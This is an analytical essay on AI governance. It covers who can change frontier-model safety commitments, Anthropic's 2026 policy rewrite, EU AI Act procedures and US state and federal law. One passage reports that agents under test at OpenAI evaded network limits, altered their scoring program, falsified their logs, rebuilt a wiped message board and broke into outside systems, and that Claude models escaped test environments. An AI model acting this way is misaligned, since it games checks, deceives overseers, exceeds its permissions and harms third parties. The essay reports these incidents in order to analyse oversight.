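Williamson would call a condition fixed if it changes slowly compared with the decision at hand. The XLRM scheme treats a condition as given if the decision maker does not control it, however fast it changes. For example, Williamson puts prices at his fastest-changing level, but a small firm cannot set the market price of a good and would have to list it under X. The conditions a participant takes as given can therefore change quickly, and it may need to check some of them every day.

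Greif and Laitin disagree with Williamson more about causes than about speed. Clan loyalty would belong to his top level, and in Genoa and Venice it did change over generations or centuries. But Williamson conjectures that such customs are mostly spontaneous, whereas the Genoese clans deliberately taught loyalty and revenge, and their political system gave them a reason to. Williamson also sees a crisis as creating an opening for change, while Greif and Laitin think it often reveals that an institution has been weakening for years. If they are right, it makes sense to monitor slow changes before any crisis comes.

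Quasi-parameters are hard to represent in the XLRM scheme, because a policy may change a factor that the analyst has listed under X, as outside everyone's control. Lempert and colleagues list the values of future decision makers there, though they also write that today's policymakers try to shape the values and institutions of their successors. These values turn out to be among the factors that matter most to whether the safety valve fails. Testing a policy against many possible values shows whether it would survive them. To learn whether the policy also makes some of those values more likely, the analyst has to suspect that effect and write it into the relationships, which the scheme allows.

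### Whose givens?

Sorting factors into those that can be changed and those that are fixed may also hide differences in power. A strong participant can create the conditions that a weak one has to accept, and a list of "outside conditions" does not show who created them. The political scientists Jack Knight and Terry Moe have similarly criticised the economics of institutions for neglecting coercion and the politics of setting up institutions. In Genoa, the clans chose to fortify their houses, and the residents they excluded from politics had to accept the fortifications as a fixed condition.

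Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient if nobody can describe a better one and put it into practice with a net gain. But a participant powerful enough to block every alternative could make a bad arrangement pass this test. Williamson accepts that there may be grounds for rebutting the presumption, and that examining them involves politics.

To meet this objection, the analyst should list separately what each participant can change and what each must take as fixed. The analyst can then see power wherever one participant can change something that another must take as fixed. In Genoa, the fortifications would be listed as changeable for the clans and fixed for everyone else. The objection then applies mainly to analyses that make a single list from the point of view of whoever is in charge.

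An analyst can usually find out who has formal authority to change a rule. It is harder to find out who keeps proposals from reaching a vote, or who persuades others that no alternative exists. Participants' own accounts are weak evidence that a condition is fixed, because a company that could change a practice may prefer to call it unavoidable.

### Five questions

An analyst can test a claim that some condition is fixed by asking:

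1. **Who could change it?** The answer should name a position or body, and should not rely only on what that body says about itself.
2. **By what procedure?** People who cannot change a rule in one forum may be able to change it in another.
3. **How fast?** The time should include the wait for a decision to take effect. A legislature can vote for a training programme long before anyone graduates from it.
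4. **At what cost?** A large company may be able to afford a change that would bankrupt a small one, so the answer can differ between participants with the same legal rights.
5. **Would it change if others acted?** Some conditions are beyond everyone's power, while others are beyond the power of anyone acting alone. Developers often describe competition with their rivals as a given, and this question tests which kind of given it is.

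The table applies the questions to the number of auditors qualified to check frontier models, assuming that training an auditor takes more than a month but much less than five years. The entries are judgments, and better evidence on training times could change them.

| Who | How fast | By what procedure | At what cost | Would it change if others acted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | One month | None; it can only outbid rivals for existing auditors | Higher fees | No | Given |
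| A developer | Five years | Long contracts with audit firms; payment for training | Money, and perhaps the auditors' independence | Yes, if the state or other developers also paid | Partly a lever |
| A state legislature | One month | None; a spending bill would come too late to train anyone | Public money | No | Given |
| A state legislature | Five years | A law that funds training or requires audits | Public money and higher costs for developers | Yes, if developers or investors demanded audits anyway | Mostly a lever |

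The developer and the legislature would both be right to plan around the shortage of auditors over one month, but neither could fairly call it fixed over five years, even though neither controls how many people choose the work. The supply of auditors could also behave like a quasi-parameter. If a legal duty to buy audits leads developers to choose the cheapest ones, the firms that grow will be those that do quick, shallow checks. After five years, the state might have many auditors but few who could find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model.

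## What can a frontier developer change on its own?

A frontier developer trains, tests and releases its own models, so it can change more about them at short notice than any regulator can. But the participants in a company have different powers. An engineer may have to accept a release date that the chief executive can move. Directors can usually replace the chief executive, and shareholders can usually replace the directors. Ostrom's three levels of rules help to identify who can make each change.

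| Level | What can change | Who decides | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Whether to start or pause training, which tests to run, whether to release a model, who may use it | Executives and the staff they authorise | How fast rivals train and release their own models |
| Collective-choice | The safety framework, meaning the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will then do | At Anthropic, the board, on a proposal from two executives | Other developers' frameworks |
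| Constitutional | The charter, the make-up of the board, the votes attached to shares | Usually directors and shareholders | Company law |

Changes at the constitutional level are slow, but they can protect decisions made at the other levels. For example, a Delaware company's charter or bylaws could require a larger majority of directors than usual to weaken its safety framework.

Using one lever can also limit the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many run for years. Anthropic chose to sign them, but its executives must now plan around them, and a long pause in training would probably leave the company paying for computing it could not fully use.

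### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of if-then commitments, under which the company would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May, included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers.

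If Anthropic could not apply these safeguards immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would not train an equally or more capable model until the security safeguards were in place.

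Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this arrangement on 24 February. The table sets out the main changes.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training without adequate safeguards | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic will delay in certain situations, which depend on its competitors |
| The most demanding safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic's own models | Recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
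| A rival that goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic makes no commitment to delay |
| Amending the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves | The same |

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an external body, before approving an amendment, but it does not need the Trust's consent.

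The new commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

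These commitments do not cover the case where a close rival has weak safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that case, and the company has promised only to explain its decision. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of other developers, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve the report, but the board and the Trust must both approve it when that comparison plays a major role in the decision.

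### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an announcement on the same day. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

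Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the later safeguards so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The policy's own reasoning is more about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

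This argument is about what a pause would achieve. Anthropic could still pause, because it controls its own training runs. It cannot control the total risk from all developers, but its old policy had tried to limit its own share of that risk whatever others did. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, so its claim that unilateral commitments would become untenable was a forecast about later safeguards and rivals.

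### How large was the change?

Critics disagreed about how much the old pledge had meant. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", because Anthropic had presented the original as unconditional. An earlier post, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had expressed doubt that the policy strictly required a pause or that Anthropic would in practice stop until it had sufficient safeguards.

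The old pledge was already conditional on what rivals did, which gives the sceptic some support. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

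Even so, the default changed. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it decided to use the exception, whereas now it may continue unless one of the listed situations applies. The footnote counts against the commenter's description of the old policy as unconditional, but the new default supports the view that the rewrite was large.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. The company kept its power to pause but gave up much of its duty to do so, which in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar is a change from "must" to "may" in most situations.

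### Why a revocable promise binds weakly

A safety framework can bind a company's staff more firmly than it binds the company. An Anthropic employee who ignores the policy may face corrective action, and colleagues can report the breach anonymously. But when the board changes the policy, nobody outside the company is responsible for penalizing the change. The pledge to pause had no "or else", meaning a sanction for breaking it, so it was a norm rather than a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense.

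In their simple model of compliance, a company keeps a promise if its gain from breaking it, *b*, is less than *d* + *ps*, the weight its leaders give to the promise plus the expected penalty. A company that may revoke its promise has another way out, at a cost *a*, which includes public criticism, the loss of staff who object, and the effort of persuading the board. It then keeps the promise only if

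*b* < min(*d* + *ps*, *a*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10, *d* is 12, *ps* is 0 and *a* is 4. The company would not break the promise, since 10 is less than 12, but it would amend it, since 10 is more than 4. A large fine for breaches would make no difference while *a* stayed at 4, so strengthening the promise requires making it harder to amend.

Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect and list the changes. It still amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some amendments strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. An amendment in July weakened an internal check. Anthropic had previously shared the full, unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance, and had relied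 on them to object if the public version left out too much. It now has to share the reports with at least 200 employees.

A policy that nobody could amend would also cause problems. In two of the four amendments, Anthropic revised capability thresholds that it thought did not track the danger well. A company that had written the old thresholds into its charter might have needed shareholder approval to correct them. A developer could let safety staff update the tests but require a large majority of directors to remove a duty to pause.

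### What the evidence on compliance shows

After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls:

- It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in steps.
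- Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that each shortfall posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases it also changed the policy. It extended the interval between tests to six months, removed the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. It said the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed work, which is plausible, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

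Anthropic's publication of this list is some evidence of good faith. It is weaker evidence of full compliance, because the company itself chose what to examine and judged how serious each lapse was. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risk low.

There is better evidence that the policy affected a burdensome decision. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. But complying when the burden is reasonable is little evidence of what a company would do if complying meant falling behind its rivals.

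Where companies publish less, outsiders may be unable to judge compliance at all. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes voluntary commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, including a promise to assess a model's safety before making it public. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek, one of the original signatories, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published these evaluations, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept its promise.

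### What OpenAI could stop, and when it knew

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Rosenbacke and colleagues take their account from a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

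Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

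Running, stopping or restarting these tests was an operational decision for OpenAI, but the incident shows that authority over a system is of little use without information. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, its executives could have stopped the tests but did not know the most important reason to do so. An information rule requiring staff to report unexplained traffic to a senior manager might have shortened the delay, but only if someone had recognised what the traffic meant.

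Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. OpenAI's first attempt at a remedy failed because the agents restored their means of communication, a technical failure that a better decision procedure would not have prevented.

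A developer cannot order another to search its records, but it can also give other developers a reason to do so by publishing an incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

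### Three questions about who can stop a decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company have the power to stop a decision, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What follows if AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to review the work?

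They also set a standard for the answers. Each should name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also describe a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has done so. These requirements help show whether a rule is used in practice or exists only on paper. A company may authorize a manager to halt a release, but outsiders have little reason to rely on that power if the manager has never used it, even in a drill.

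Three measures correspond to the questions. Under the first, the company would record every consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would later add what happened. The company would publish a summary naming the decision maker but keep the names of junior challengers confidential. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

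Managers who are named as responsible for a decision may fear blame and choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate this risk with a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging decision makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on whether the decision turned out well.

The third question leads to two published "clocks", one measuring how long the company took to build a model and the other how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed in advance. A widening gap would be a sign that checking is falling behind, but it would not show that a model is dangerous, since a review's length does not determine its quality. The company would therefore also publish in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues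 expect companies to manipulate the clocks, for example by starting the building clock late, and want an outside supervisor to keep them.

### Can embedded evaluators stop anything?

The remaining measure is to give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this as part of a wider proposal, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Embedded evaluators could see much more than an outside tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks, and they might notice a warning that staff had missed or played down.

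But access does not give outsiders authority over a release. In Ostrom's terms, the companies have promised new boundary rules, which let outsiders in, and new information rules, which let them see things. Giving an evaluator a veto over a release would also require changing the choice and aggregation rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

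Anthropic compared its plan with bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the plan lacks. A bank cannot stop its supervisors' pay when it dislikes their conclusions. Supervisors have a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. And they can act, for example by blocking a dividend or requiring the bank to raise more capital.

The proposed alternative is a supervisor inside each company, paid from a fund that all participating developers pay into. The supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive.

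Under Anthropic's policy as of February 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve a risk report when comparisons with other developers played a major role in the decision to go ahead. If the Trust counts as an outside body, its power to withhold approval is a partial exception to the claim that no outsider can stop anything. But this power is narrow. The company judges whether the comparisons played a major role, and the board could amend the requirement after consulting the Trust, even without its agreement.

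A supervisor with stop authority might not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about the bank for years, but it did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor at a frontier developer would also depend on the company for information and expertise, and might hope to work there later.

### From publication to contract to law

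Rosenbacke and colleagues divide their proposals by who must agree to them. A developer can act on its own to publish its decision procedures, the names of its decision makers and its two clocks, without revealing much about its technology or promising to slow down. Giving an outsider the power to order a stop requires a contract, and making that arrangement last requires a law.

A commitment can bind a developer through publication, contract or statute. Publishing a commitment creates a norm, which the developer can easily abandon, as Anthropic did with most of its duty to pause. A contract gives another party a claim if the developer breaks it, but binds only those who sign. A developer could still withdraw, restructure or move its work to a country that the contract does not reach, and it would have most reason to do so when having to stop threatened years of work. A statute can bind companies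 that never agreed to it.

The contract would also put the first company to sign it at a disadvantage if it had to stop while its rivals continued. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the stops on training and release to take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. For now they ask only for publication, the one part a single developer can carry out entirely on its own.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support this gradual approach with fifty older mechanisms for checking decisions, from referees to quarantine, and report that almost all of them began as a single rule adopted by one party. The list is good evidence that such beginnings are possible, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because the examples are illustrative and a search for familiar mechanisms will miss rules that were adopted and later forgotten. They accept that the theories they cite do not establish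 that their measures would work. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### What a revocable framework can leave behind

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reply that a promise may be useful even if the developer later revokes it. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that these frameworks informed laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but others agree with much of it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The sceptical LessWrong post also called Anthropic's policy a likely "substantial catalyst" for similar ones.

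It is less clear how much credit Anthropic deserves. Anthropic wrote that it designed its policy in the spirit of a framework introduced by the testing organisation METR, and of government proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. The other developers may have been responding to the same ideas and pressures.

The frameworks also produce information that would otherwise stay inside companies. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July. Legislators can start with these documents to learn which capabilities developers consider dangerous and how uncertain their tests are.

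The law has adopted some parts of developers' voluntary policies more fully than others. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state can now enforce what was previously a voluntary promise. But each developer still writes its own framework. If it can easily rewrite that framework, a penalty for failing to follow it may have little effect, for the same reason that a fine made no difference in the numerical example. Anthropic also addresses these laws partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so not every promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy becomes a legal duty.

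## What can regulators change themselves, and what needs a legislature?

The agency that enforces a statute often cannot change it. Legislatures usually write the main duties themselves and delegate some details to an agency, which can update those details without a new law. If a delegated detail goes out of date, the agency can correct it within months. If the outdated detail is in the statute itself, the agency must keep enforcing it until the legislature amends the law.

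### One number in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that give rise to this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

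A common estimate of the computation used in training is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens (pieces of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

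A developer cannot change the threshold, but it can plan a smaller training run, comply with the duties, or argue that its model is an exception. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has. Under the Act's recitals, developers are expected to know in advance whether they will meet it, because they have to allocate computing power before training starts. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer asking for an exception must base its case on what the model can do.

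The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate individual models as posing systemic risk, even those with smaller training runs. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria.

The Commission can also change the threshold for everyone through a delegated act, a binding measure that the statute empowers it to adopt. Article 51 requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would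 no longer apply to it. The Commission could then lower the threshold or add another one. It could also raise the threshold if many models above it were no longer among the most advanced.

*Article 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the procedure. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Once it adopts the act, it notifies the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Either body can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

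Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot edit it. The EU treaties make rejection fairly hard, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent from the vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Ostrom calls such voting requirements aggregation rules. Here they favour the Commission, because an act takes effect unless its opponents gather enough votes.

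Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegated power. Revocation can take effect the day after publication, although acts already in force stay valid. The delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. The first deadline for opposing renewal falls around the start of May 2029.

Rewriting Article 51 itself takes new legislation to amend the EU AI Act. Only the Commission can propose it, and both Parliament and the Council have to agree.

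For a developer, the threshold is an operational rule. Articles 51 and 97 contain the collective-choice rules for changing it, and the treaties contain the constitutional rules. A developer must take the threshold as given over any period, but the Commission could change it within a year.

### Powers the Commission gained in August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may also ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU.

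A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from August 2026. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

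The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says that the companies volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, says that formal proceedings might open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had sent only information requests and was assessing the replies.

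It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act's reach is disputed.

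The wording of the exclusion supports the lawyers' reading, because it depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market and does not mention escape. The Commission has a better argument if it treats the incidents as evidence of how a company assesses the risks of models it already sells. Either way, the Commission can act on its own interpretation of what the Act covers, but that interpretation does not bind the EU courts, which make the final decision.

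The Commission also needs somewhere to carry out evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Until these work, it can legally test models independently but must rely on others for much of the practical capacity.

### What needed a full law

The Commission could change the threshold by itself, but it had no power to postpone most of the Act's deadlines. To delay the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, it had to propose an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, because standards bodies were late with technical standards and member states were late in setting up the authorities and checks that companies needed.

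The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the amendments Parliament adopted in March. Parliament and the Council of the European Union reached a deal on 7 May, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*. The final text, from June, is in the Council's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026).

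| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts amendments |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its formal position |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council complete the law |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes it in its Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force |

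The Omnibus took 250 days, or just over eight months, to go from proposal to entry into force, while the original AI Act took more than three years. Lawmakers had a strong reason to hurry in 2026, because many of the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August, six days after the Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Omnibus also gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts, including a power to limit some of the Act's requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate to an equivalent standard. The Commission can therefore make the next adjustment of that kind without another Omnibus.

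### What American agencies can do without Congress

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so its agencies rely on older laws and voluntary agreements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies in most industries for unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If a developer advertised a safety promise and secretly broke it, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The developer could then be penalized for breaking a promise that was otherwise only a norm. But the FTC's power to punish deception doesn't give it general authority to make every developer adopt a safety framework.

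Stretching an old statute to cover a new problem has also become riskier. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Agencies face less risk where a statute plainly covers the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports one such case, an interim Commerce Department rule on Chinese developers' remote use of restricted chips.

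The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, is part of the Commerce Department. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the center's voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A developer can decline to sign, and a future commerce secretary could close or reshape the center. The Trump administration already renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

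Legislators have proposed making the center permanent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would establish it in law and give it $300 million over three years. A text from the House Science Committee would require the commerce secretary to set up a similar center within 60 days of enactment.

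Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to committee on 23 July and lists no later action.

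### What the states have enacted

State legislatures have moved faster. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

When a legislature writes a definition into a statute, only another statute can change it, unless the legislature has delegated that power. SB 53 does not delegate it. The law directs California's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year and recommend updates, but the legislature must adopt any changes, and the governor can veto them.

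The legislatures in New York and Illinois can also rewrite the definitions in their laws with the governor's approval or by overriding a veto, while an agency can alter them only if the statute clearly allows it. The same question of who may make changes applies to the standards for outside checks under two other Californian measures, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors. An agency that can write those standards could make audits stricter without changing the definition of which developers need them.

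A governor is in a weaker position than the Council or the European Parliament, because a governor usually has to accept or reject a whole bill and cannot withdraw delegated powers later. But a threatened veto can change a bill before it passes. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

State bills can also fail without a vote against them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and its timing does not prove that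 it caused the bill to fail. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

### Can the federal government override the states?

Preemption is the principle that a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. It follows from the US Constitution, so state legislatures cannot change it. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by saying which ones it overrides. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, for example when a company cannot obey both laws.

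Preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose federal law requires developers to report incidents within 30 days and a state requires reports within 15. A ceiling would remove the state's stricter deadline, but a floor would leave it in force. If another state allowed 60 days, a floor would displace that weaker rule. A state law that requires more detailed reports but allows more time is harder to classify as stricter or weaker, so a court or agency would have to decide whether it survives.

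Supporters in Congress have so far failed to pass federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* describes two failed attempts to attach preemption to unrelated legislation and a later plan to add it to a package on children's online safety.

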